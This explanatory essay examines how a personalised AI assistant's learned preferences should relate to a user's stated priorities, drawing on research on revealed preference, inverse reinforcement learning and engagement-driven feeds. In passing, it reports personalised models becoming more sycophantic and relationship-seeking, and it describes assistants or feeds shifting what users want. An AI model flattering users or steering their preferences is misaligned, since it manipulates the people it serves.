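# Limiting how far an AI assistant's learned preferences may move from a user's stated priorities

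## What is being kept close to what?

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot, planner or software agent that adjusts its answers to the individual using it. The user gives it some information on purpose, through instructions or settings such as "I'm vegetarian" or "keep answers short". The assistant infers the rest from which suggestions the user accepts, what they keep asking about, and what is in their email and photos if they have connected them. The two kinds of information can conflict. Someone who asks for healthy dinners may order pizza four nights a week, and an assistant that learns from the orders will eventually start suggesting pizza.

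Its designers can let that happen, or they can limit how far the assistant's picture of the user may move from what she said. They can use a soft pull, which is a penalty that discourages departure without ruling it out, or a hard limit (also called a clamp), which is a bound the picture can't cross whatever the evidence. Either way, they have to choose a reference point from which to measure departure and a quantity to limit, and there are several candidates for each.

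### An assistant that plans evenings

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan her evenings and explicitly tells it to give health a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and entertainment 0.2. These goals and their relative weights are her *declared priorities*. Over the next few months, she mostly turns down the gym and watches television. An analyst who ignored her declared priorities and looked for the weights that best explain her choices would get 0.2 for health, 0.3 for family and 0.5 for entertainment. These are the *behaviour-fitted weights*.

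The assistant rates each plan from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies each rating $s$ by the weight $w$ of that goal, and adds up the results:

$$\text{total} = w_{\text{health}}\,s_{\text{health}} + w_{\text{family}}\,s_{\text{family}} + w_{\text{ent}}\,s_{\text{ent}}$$

| Plan | Health | Family | Entertainment | Total with declared priorities | Total with behaviour-fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
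| A: exercise | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| B: television | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

With the declared priorities, exercise gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, twice the total for television. With the weights fitted to behaviour, television gets twice the total for exercise.

The assistant acts on another set of numbers, its *learned weights*. These might start at the declared priorities and move towards the behaviour-fitted weights as evidence builds up. Even a partial move can change what the assistant proposes. If the weight on health falls and the weight on entertainment rises by equal steps, the two plans tie when both weights reach 0.35. After one more small step, an assistant that always proposes the plan with the highest total will propose television every night.

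Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, which is what a person says she wants when asked, from a *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers she wants from her choices. The observer can be wrong. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) gives the example that Google's assistant may assume from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Which kind of evidence deserves more trust is a separate dispute.

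### Putting a number on the distance

To require that learned weights stay near the declared ones, a designer needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the largest change in any single weight, which is 0.3 in the example. Machine-learning researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

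Take $p$ as the new weights and $q$ as the reference point. Each goal then contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old weight, multiplied by the new weight. The unit is the nat, so called because the logarithm is the natural one. The user's weights are shares of importance and not chances of anything, but they are non-negative and add up to 1, so the formula accepts them. From the declared priorities to the behaviour-fitted weights it gives

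$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.183 + 0 + 0.458 = 0.275 \text{ nats.}$$

A value of zero would mean that the two sets of weights are identical.

The divergence grows slowly near the reference point and faster further out. Halfway between the two sets of weights, where exercise and television tie, it is only about 0.071 nats, a quarter of the full 0.275. So a cap of 0.1 nats looks strict, but it would let the assistant switch all her evenings to television.

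The divergence generally depends on the direction of measurement. Both directions give 0.275 here only because two weights have swapped places. If her behaviour had pointed to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the divergence would be 0.498 nats with her declared priorities as the reference and 0.585 the other way round. If she had declared a weight of zero for entertainment, any positive learned weight on it would make the first of these infinite. A penalty based on that divergence would then permanently rule out entertainment, which is probably more than she meant.

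### Policies, reward models and a different reference point

In AI training, KL divergence usually compares policies. A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses each possible action or answer. For example, an assistant that suggests an evening activity might propose exercise with probability 0.9 and television with probability 0.1. A language model's policy gives a probability to every text it could produce in reply to a prompt.

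Developers often shape policies through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or grade a system's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments as a numerical score. They then adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher. The judgments can be as simple as accepting or rejecting an offer of help. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Proactive Agent, whose reward model learned from judgments of this kind.

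The reference point in this sort of training is normally the model before training, which can be far from anything the user said. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama model on individual people's ratings of chatbot answers. They used a related method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A coefficient, β, controls how far the personalised model may move from the original.

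Their system gives each user a set of numbers for mixing shared learned components, much like the evening planner's learned weights. But the components have no labels such as "health" or "family", and β ties the result to off-the-shelf Llama. An evening planner built this way, with a strong pull towards Llama, would stay close to how a generic assistant plans an evening. If the generic assistant leans towards television, the user's planner would too, whatever priorities she had declared.

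### Drift in the estimate, in the conduct and in the person

Drift means movement away from the declared priorities, and it can happen in three places. The assistant's *estimate* drifts when its learned weights move, for example from 0.5 on health to 0.4. Its *conduct* drifts when what it proposes, or how it proposes it, no longer fits the declared priorities. The *person* drifts when she comes to want something else. That change is an *induced change* if the assistant's conduct caused it, but not if it came from something like a knee injury or the birth of a child.

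Suppose the designers fix the learned weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This stops the estimate from drifting, but the assistant's conduct can still drift because the totals also depend on how it rates each plan. If it starts to count an evening on the sofa as recovery and raises television's health rating from 0.1 to 0.7, television's total rises to 0.51 and beats exercise, even though her weights haven't changed.

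How much a change in weights affects the system's proposals also depends on how strongly the system favours plans with higher totals. One common rule picks each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{total}/\tau}$, where a higher τ, the "temperature", makes the choice more random. With τ at 0.1 and only these two plans, switching from the declared to the behaviour-fitted weights cuts the probability of picking exercise from 89% to 11%, a divergence of 1.64 nats between the two policies. With τ at 1, the same switch cuts it from 55% to 45%, a divergence of 0.02 nats. The distance between the weights is 0.275 nats in both cases.

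Real assistants show a similar gap between what they store and what they do. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists overlooked corrections among the known problems with Google's system. For example, a user says that she doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later the assistant suggests a steakhouse. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT applies the preferences it has stored, and The Decoder reported that the score rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent with the company's newer memory system, a big improvement but still well short of reliable. An assistant's behavior can also change in ways that no list of goal weights would show. The models that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings became more sycophantic, more relationship-seeking and more verbose.

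Limiting the assistant's conduct does not limit its estimate of the user's preferences. A rule could require exercise on at least half the evenings while the stored profile's value for health fell to 0.2. The user would notice nothing until the rule lapsed or another feature began to use the profile.

Neither limit applies to changes in the user herself. Suppose the weights and the proposals both stay where she put them, but every night the assistant adds that there is always television if she's tired. She takes it up on this more and more often, and a year later she sincerely declares entertainment at 0.5. Measured against her new declaration, the assistant hasn't drifted at all. She may also change for reasons of her own and forget about the setting, so that the unchanged weights are now wrong. Venkatachary gives an example of a missed life change in which the assistant suggests an anniversary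 dinner with a partner the user is no longer with.

### What current assistants keep on file

The idea that people weigh the same concerns differently is common in research on assistants. Xuan and colleagues include "domain prioritization" among their categories of preference, and give the example of a user who puts energy efficiency ahead of convenience. Commercial products, however, mostly store text rather than weights. According to Kirk and colleagues, they typically personalise by inserting information about the user into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Stated and inferred preferences can therefore both reach the model as sentences.

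ChatGPT has a separate field where users state what they want the assistant to consider. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the field holds up to 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others, and the text applies to all chats. Users ask for some saved memories, and ChatGPT can save others on its own initiative. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while OpenAI says that details drawn from past chats change over time.

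The inferred record of users' preferences has grown quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that builds its memory of the user in the background from many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists the preferences this memory should carry forward, mixing instructions, personal constraints such as vegetarianism, and "implicit preferences" such as those that follow from where someone lives. OpenAI made the change partly because the older saved memories went out of date and, as Thurrott quoted the company, could contradict one another. Users can read and correct a summary of the new memory, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave things out, so a user who compares it with her stated priorities may not see everything the system has inferred.

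The other large assistants have a similar split:

- **Claude.** Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions that apply to every conversation, along with narrower ones for individual projects. Memory is separate. Claude now adds topics to it during a chat without waiting for the user to say "remember this", according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and users can read, edit or delete each topic.
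- **Gemini.** It draws on past chats, the user's own instructions and any Google apps she has connected. Google offers a switch that turns personalisation off for a single chat, and the switch disables all of these together, so a user can't use it to drop the inferences and keep her instructions.
- **Microsoft 365 Copilot.** Microsoft distinguishes custom instructions, saved memories and details inferred from chat history. Copilot may update or discard the inferred details as it goes. A user can delete them by switching off the chat-history setting, but if she switches it back on within 30 days, Microsoft notes, Copilot restores them.

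The general movement is towards inference, and it isn't obvious that users asked for it. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants, people looked more favourably on methods that ask for preferences explicitly than on methods that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. (That is itself a stated preference.)

None of these companies' help pages on instructions and memory gives a general rule for when the two conflict. OpenAI calls custom instructions "direct guidance", and OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends them for stable preferences and memory for recurring context, but this advice doesn't settle which takes priority. Under Microsoft's retention rules, declared information lasts longer than inferred details, but this doesn't give it priority in any particular answer.

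The closest thing to a rule for resolving conflicts concerns tone. ChatGPT users can pick a personality from a menu, and OpenAI says a saved memory that conflicts with it, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the personality's style. ChatGPT can save some memories without being asked, so a preference it picked up itself could in principle override one the user selected. Google's remedy for a wrong inference is for the user to correct it in the chat, which suggests that the user's latest statement should take priority, although the steakhouse example shows that it sometimes doesn't.

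The evening planner's user could write "health first, then family, then entertainment" into the instructions of any of these products, and a year of conversations about television series could then build up in its memory. With Claude, that memory might be lopsided from the start because, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default doesn't store sensitive topics, including health. It could therefore store her questions about what to watch but not those about her blood pressure. Whether the instructions or the memory prevailed on a given evening would depend on the model's training and on how each was worded, and she would have no published rule to check the answer against.

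## Can a person's values be read from behaviour alone?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could learn what people prefer by watching what they choose. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a change in prices had left her better off. If this works for shopping, it might also work for planning a user's evenings. The assistant could ignore her stated priorities and work out her values from the log of plans she accepted and rejected.

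Economists traditionally derived choices from preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. The choices do have to be consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, roughly, someone who picks television when exercise is available shouldn't pick exercise on another evening when television is available. If a person satisfies this axiom for every set of options, her choices look exactly like those of someone who always picks the highest available option in a fixed ranking.

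Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a family of sharply different theories, so no single objection defeats them all. The arguments below mostly don't affect a theory that only predicts next week's choices. They challenge the further claim that a person's choices show what she wants, which an assistant would need to infer her values from her behaviour.

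### Consistent choices can still mislead

One objection comes from *Rational fools* (1977, reissued in 2015), in which the economist Amartya Sen argues that economists must make room for commitment, which means doing something because one thinks one should, even when it reduces one's own welfare. Suppose the evening planner's user visits a dull uncle every Thursday out of duty. An assistant that inferred from these visits that the user enjoys family evenings might propose longer visits.

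Commitment can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which breaks the axiom, but table manners explain both choices. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

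Habits and mistaken beliefs can produce consistent choices that don't reflect what a person wants. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer might conclude that he prefers that candidate, when he would have picked whichever file was on top. In the paper's most extreme case, a mental quirk or a bad rule of thumb leads a person to always pick the option that makes him least happy. His choices are fully consistent, but the ranking inferred from them is the reverse of his real one.

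Rubinstein and Salant recommend recording more than the options and the choice, such as the order in which the options appeared. An evening planner could do this easily, and shuffling the list would show whether the user just picks whatever is at the top. But this only helps with errors the designers have thought of.

### Four people with the same log

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty with *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from her behaviour. These methods represent the goals as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the combined result of two things an observer does not see directly: the reward function, and the procedure by which the person turns what she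 wants into what she does, including all her biases and lapses.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable procedure for choosing actions. The proof is that, for any behaviour, there is a procedure that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

That procedure is silly, but the evening planner shows that sensible ones cause the same trouble. Suppose the user picks plans by the noisy rule from the previous section, with a temperature of 0.1. If she really has the behaviour-fitted weights, she picks television over exercise on 89% of evenings. Now compare her with three other people:

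| Her situation | Her weights (health, family, entertainment) | How she chooses | Evenings with television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values television | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | Usually picks the higher total | 89% |
| Gives in to temptation | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Same, but temptation distorts the totals | 89% |
| Defeats herself | −0.2, −0.3, −0.5 | Usually picks the lower total | 89% |
| Doesn't care | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a routine with the same frequencies | 89% |

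The second person is the important one. She values health as she declared, but at the moment of choice an entertaining plan looks better to her than it is and a healthy one looks worse. If temptation adds 0.3 times the difference between a plan's entertainment and health ratings, the total on which she acts is

$$0.5\,s_{\text{health}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{family}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{ent}} + 0.3\,(s_{\text{ent}} - s_{\text{health}}) = 0.2\,s_{\text{health}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{family}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{ent}}$$

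The right-hand side is the total that the first person uses, so the two people will choose with the same probabilities from any list of plans, including concerts, swimming and dinner with the uncle. An observer couldn't tell them apart even with ten more years of logs. Yet the first person would be glad of an assistant that proposes television, while the second would want one that proposes exercise.

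Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, though it might lead the assistant to assume that it is dealing with the first person, who has no temptation term. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the procedure together. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. A few extra lines of code turn that description into an absurd explanation, for example that the person wants precisely whatever she does and never makes a mistake. The absurd explanations are therefore among the shortest. Reversing both the reward function and the procedure, as in the third row of the table, also adds almost nothing to the length.

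The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. It holds for languages in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, that a realistic account of a human being is longer than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that an accurate description of human biases would need a lot of detail.

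### An assumption from outside the log

People do work out what their friends want, and often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't get from observing behaviour. An assistant also needs such assumptions to infer a user's values from behaviour.

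To get the behaviour-fitted weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the analyst assumed that the user's mistakes are random and average out over many evenings. Mistakes caused by temptation aren't random, since temptation leads the user to the sofa every time. The weights therefore depend on the analyst's assumption as well as the data, and calling them "what the data show" overstates the evidence for them.

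A declaration is another candidate. The assistant could assume that the user meant the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 she declared, and treat any gap between them and her behaviour as error. Strictly speaking, this doesn't escape the theorem, because typing numbers into a settings page is also behaviour, and someone could do it out of politeness or boredom. The declaration has a special role because the designers decided to believe it over the rest of her behaviour.

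A hard limit on learned weights determines how much of the gap between a user's stated priorities and her behaviour can count as what she wants. Suppose she gives health a weight of 0.5, her evenings suggest 0.2, and no learned weight may move more than 0.1 from its declared value. The weight on health can then fall only to 0.4, and the assistant will in effect treat the remaining distance to 0.2 as her mistake, however many evenings point that way. With no limit, a sufficiently long log eventually makes the whole gap count as what she wants. Both designs therefore depend on an assumption about how wrong people can be about themselves.

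### More television, less benefit

Temptation matters more when the assistant also chooses what to offer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users better off but can observe only how much they consume. Each user has an impulsive System 1, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a forward-looking System 2, which decides whether to visit the platform in the first place.

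Think of the items as television episodes. Each episode gives system 2 an average value of $\bar v$ as long as she is still interested, and costs her $W$, the value of what she could have done instead. After each one she remains interested with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, she would like to stop, but with probability $p$ each episode hooks system 1 and she watches another. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits at all, her expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of episodes $T$ are

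$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the episodes she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she would rather have stopped. Moreishness adds to the count and subtracts from the benefit. With $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$:

| Episodes on offer | $q$ | $p$ | Expected number watched | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
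| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hold her interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

In the second and third rows she watches four episodes. An assistant that counted episodes would rate the two outcomes equally, though she is twice as well off as before in one and only half as well off in the other. If it kept making the episodes harder to stop watching, the count would rise until her benefit reached zero, and just past that point she would quit entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises viewing always leaves the user with zero benefit.

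This doesn't happen with all content. They show that when the most-consumed content is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, one of two things must be true. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Conversely, following consumption is fairly safe if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is of similar value. Suppose $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and average values stay within $\beta$ of some central value $v_0$. Then maximising consumption costs the user at most

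$$2\beta\,T_{\text{best}} + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T_{\text{best}}$ is how much she would consume of the content that is best for her. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.1$, $v_0 = 3$ and $T_{\text{best}} = 2$, the loss is at most about 0.56, compared with a total benefit of about 4. So an assistant could reasonably learn from behaviour when it is choosing between recipes for salad, and should be more careful with anything that plays the next episode automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against treating every appeal to system 1 as harmful, because gripping content is often better content too.

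The paper acknowledges that its model makes a normative assumption, which someone could reject, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. On that view, the woman on the sofa may know what she likes, and her answers on the settings page may reflect what she thought she ought to like.

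### The trouble with asking

Stated preferences can be unreliable too. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference to report and put one together when asked. In the classic experiments, which began in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic gave people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a smaller chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their preference depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino showed the same pattern.

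Irrelevant details matter too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and another study in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values. The evening planner's user may never have thought of her life in terms of three weights until a settings page asked for them. If it had asked how many evenings a week she wanted to exercise, she might have said two, which is hard to square with a weight of 0.5 on health. (Construction isn't purely a point in favour of behaviour, though. The people choosing between bets were making choices, and a list of evening plans can shape an answer as easily as a questionnaire can.)

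People also have limited insight into why they judge as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

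How much this weakens the declared priorities depends on what they are for. Nisbett and Wilson give good reason to doubt "health 0.5" as a description of what drives the user's choices, and her log is better evidence of that. But she doesn't need to understand her past choices to give it as an instruction about what should count from now on. Assistants' settings pages rarely make clear whether users are supposed to enter a description or an instruction.

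People's stated priorities can also flatter them. Political scientists who compare survey answers with official turnout records regularly find people who say they voted but didn't. A user alone with an app has fewer people to impress, but she may still want to be the sort of person who puts health first. Franklin and colleagues list dishonest answers and the effects of wording among the standard weaknesses of stated preferences. The size of the gap between words and choices, including in experiments with AI systems, has to be measured.

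### Using each to check the other

The best reply to both sets of objections is that words and behaviour tend to be wrong in different ways. Temptation affects what the user does at nine in the evening more than what she writes on a form, whereas self-flattery has more effect on the form. If temptation can only lower the weight on health that an analyst infers from her log, and self-flattery can only raise the weight she declares, then her real weight lies between the inferred 0.2 and the declared 0.5, a range that neither source could establish alone.

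This still relies on assumptions about which way each error points, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies it must, but they are weaker than assuming that one of the sources is right. These assumptions can also be wrong. An injured knee might keep her at home for months, or she might have declared a low weight on entertainment because she filled in the form the morning after a late night. The range also doesn't justify using its midpoint. For health the midpoint is 0.35, where exercise and television tie, so the assistant would have no basis for choosing which to propose.

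It is better to find out what caused the disagreement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use occasional satisfaction surveys to decide how far to trust their much larger stock of behavioural data. If changes that increase viewing also lower reported satisfaction, viewing is a bad guide for that kind of content. In their model, satisfaction that rises with the length of a session and then falls is a sign of content that is valuable but hard to stop. Some behaviour is also informative, since a user whose sessions get longer while her visits get rarer may be avoiding something she finds hard to stop. The evening planner could ask its user for a rating on a few mornings after television and a few after the gym, which would take her seconds.

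The assistant can also show the user what it has inferred. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose that a recommender tell users which preferences it has inferred, so that they can say whether these match their broader preferences. In their example, a system infers that a user likes 1970s musicals. If the user rejects that description, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly rather than a drastic change in taste. They also point out that someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which a log of what she watched can't show.

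The evening planner might send the message "You've chosen television on most evenings this month. Should I plan for more of it?" The user's answer would be another statement of her priorities, with the same weaknesses as the first, except that this time she would give it knowing how she had spent her evenings.

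## How well do stated priorities predict what people choose?

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two AI agents, one given a person's own description of what she wants and the other a record of what she has chosen, to see which better predicted her next choices. The study used a series of lotteries with 267 American adults.

Each subject chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict. Subjects had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

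| What the agent knew about the subject | New choices it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices predicted what people chose slightly better than written instructions did. Compared with having neither, the choices improved prediction by nine points and the instructions by six. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided both were between lotteries where neither was obviously better.

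The subjects seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's instructions, drawn from the same choices, did about as well as the choices, so written instructions can convey the information, though Claude's were more than six times as long as the subjects'. Instructions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the subjects' own. People whose choices followed the standard theory of rational choice under risk showed no significant gap between the two methods. The gap was wider for people with less orderly preferences, which are hard to put into a sentence. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller.

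Results also varied a lot between subjects. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked subjects which agent should act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So a switch between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my behaviour" would be a poor way for the evening planner to find out which predicts its user better.

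When an agent had both a user's written instructions and a record of her past behaviour, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who moved the same instructions and history from one assistant to another could therefore get different plans.

Asking better questions can remove some of the difficulty of writing instructions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an interview in which a language model asks a user about refinements and edge cases before building a social media feed for them. Users preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time, preferred the comparison feed 29% of the time, and were neutral otherwise. The preference was strongest among users whose first description had left out what was particular to them.

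### Two sets of weights for the same emails

The closest parallel to the evening planner comes from Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards the participants ranked these four factors by importance. Lai and colleagues then built one set of weights from the rankings and another from the choices:

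| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' rankings | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 57.7% |
| Participants' choices | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 61.3% |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 58.9% |

Participants ranked urgency first on average, yet it had no overall relation to which emails they wanted help with. This may be partly because wanting help with deadlines sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Memory may also be a factor, since participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time but in 66% of the comments they wrote afterwards.

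Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour rather than from settings pages, but their numbers support only a weaker conclusion. The 3.6-point difference is 27 of 750 choices, and the behavioural weights had an advantage because they were derived from the same 750 choices they were then used to predict. A machine-learning model tested on choices it hadn't seen scored 60.5%, which is probably the fairer comparison. The stated weights also exaggerate the differences in how people ranked their priorities. Urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the conversion gave them weights of 0.40 and 0.30.

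The KL divergence of the behavioural weights from the stated weights is about 0.54 nats, roughly twice the 0.275 nats in the evening planner's case. Yet replacing one set with the other changed accuracy by less than four points. Even a large change in the weights affects accuracy only if it changes which option ranks first. Apparently it didn't for most pairs of emails, or the changes that improved accuracy and those that reduced it largely offset each other.

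### Scoring by something other than the next choice

Both experiments score a method by how well it predicts choices, so their design favours behavioural data. In the lottery experiment, seven of the 13 new pairs were earlier pairs with slight changes or higher stakes, and subjects answered both sets in the same session. An agent that knew a subject's earlier answers therefore had a clear advantage.

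This is mostly harmless with lotteries, since few people choose one lottery while wishing they wanted the other. It is less safe when temptation affects the choice. Suppose a user says she prioritizes exercise, but temptation leads her to pick television instead on 89% of evenings. An agent that always predicts television would be right 89% of the time, while one that follows her stated priorities would be right 11% of the time. These scores would be the same if she simply loved television. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when something like a bias towards the present makes her choices differ from what she says.

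Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) used several other measures in an experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained a recommender on each kind of answer. They then tested the recommenders on 6,488 new people. The results below cover the 2,504 for whom the two recommendations differed. Feelings were measured on seven-point scales.

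| | Recommended what they actually wanted | Recommended what they ideally wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the recommender that targeted their ideals. The other recommender got more clicks, so a company that looked only at clicks would have picked it.

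The evidence that people were "better off" is only what they said moments after reading a single article. The ideal-based recommender favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and someone who has just read about pensions may feel she ought to say it did her good. But the experiment does show that data on behaviour and ideals can be used together. The recommender predicted a new person's ideals from which other articles she said she would read now or save for later, because its designers had trained it to predict ideals rather than clicks.

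Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar effort on a much larger scale, using a survey that asks people how well the short video they have just watched matches their interests. When Meta's older rules, which inferred interests from behaviour, marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. This comparison has the opposite bias, since it scores a model trained on survey answers by how well it predicts survey answers. A live trial among more than 10 million users is more persuasive. The new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Following what people say they want can evidently increase engagement too, at least when the old guesses about their interests were this poor.

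### When the feed follows engagement

Social media feeds are a large real-world example of a system that follows behaviour, because they usually rank posts by how likely the user is to reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these.

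Overall, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards people on the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So time spent was a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted in general, but a bad one in politics, where anger holds people's attention.

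Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each user said she wanted most, and it was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, while hostility towards the user's own side fell. This may be partly because each feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, which may have included few civil tweets from opponents. Still, people's considered answers aren't always more high-minded than their clicks, since someone can calmly and sincerely ask to see less of people who disagree with her.

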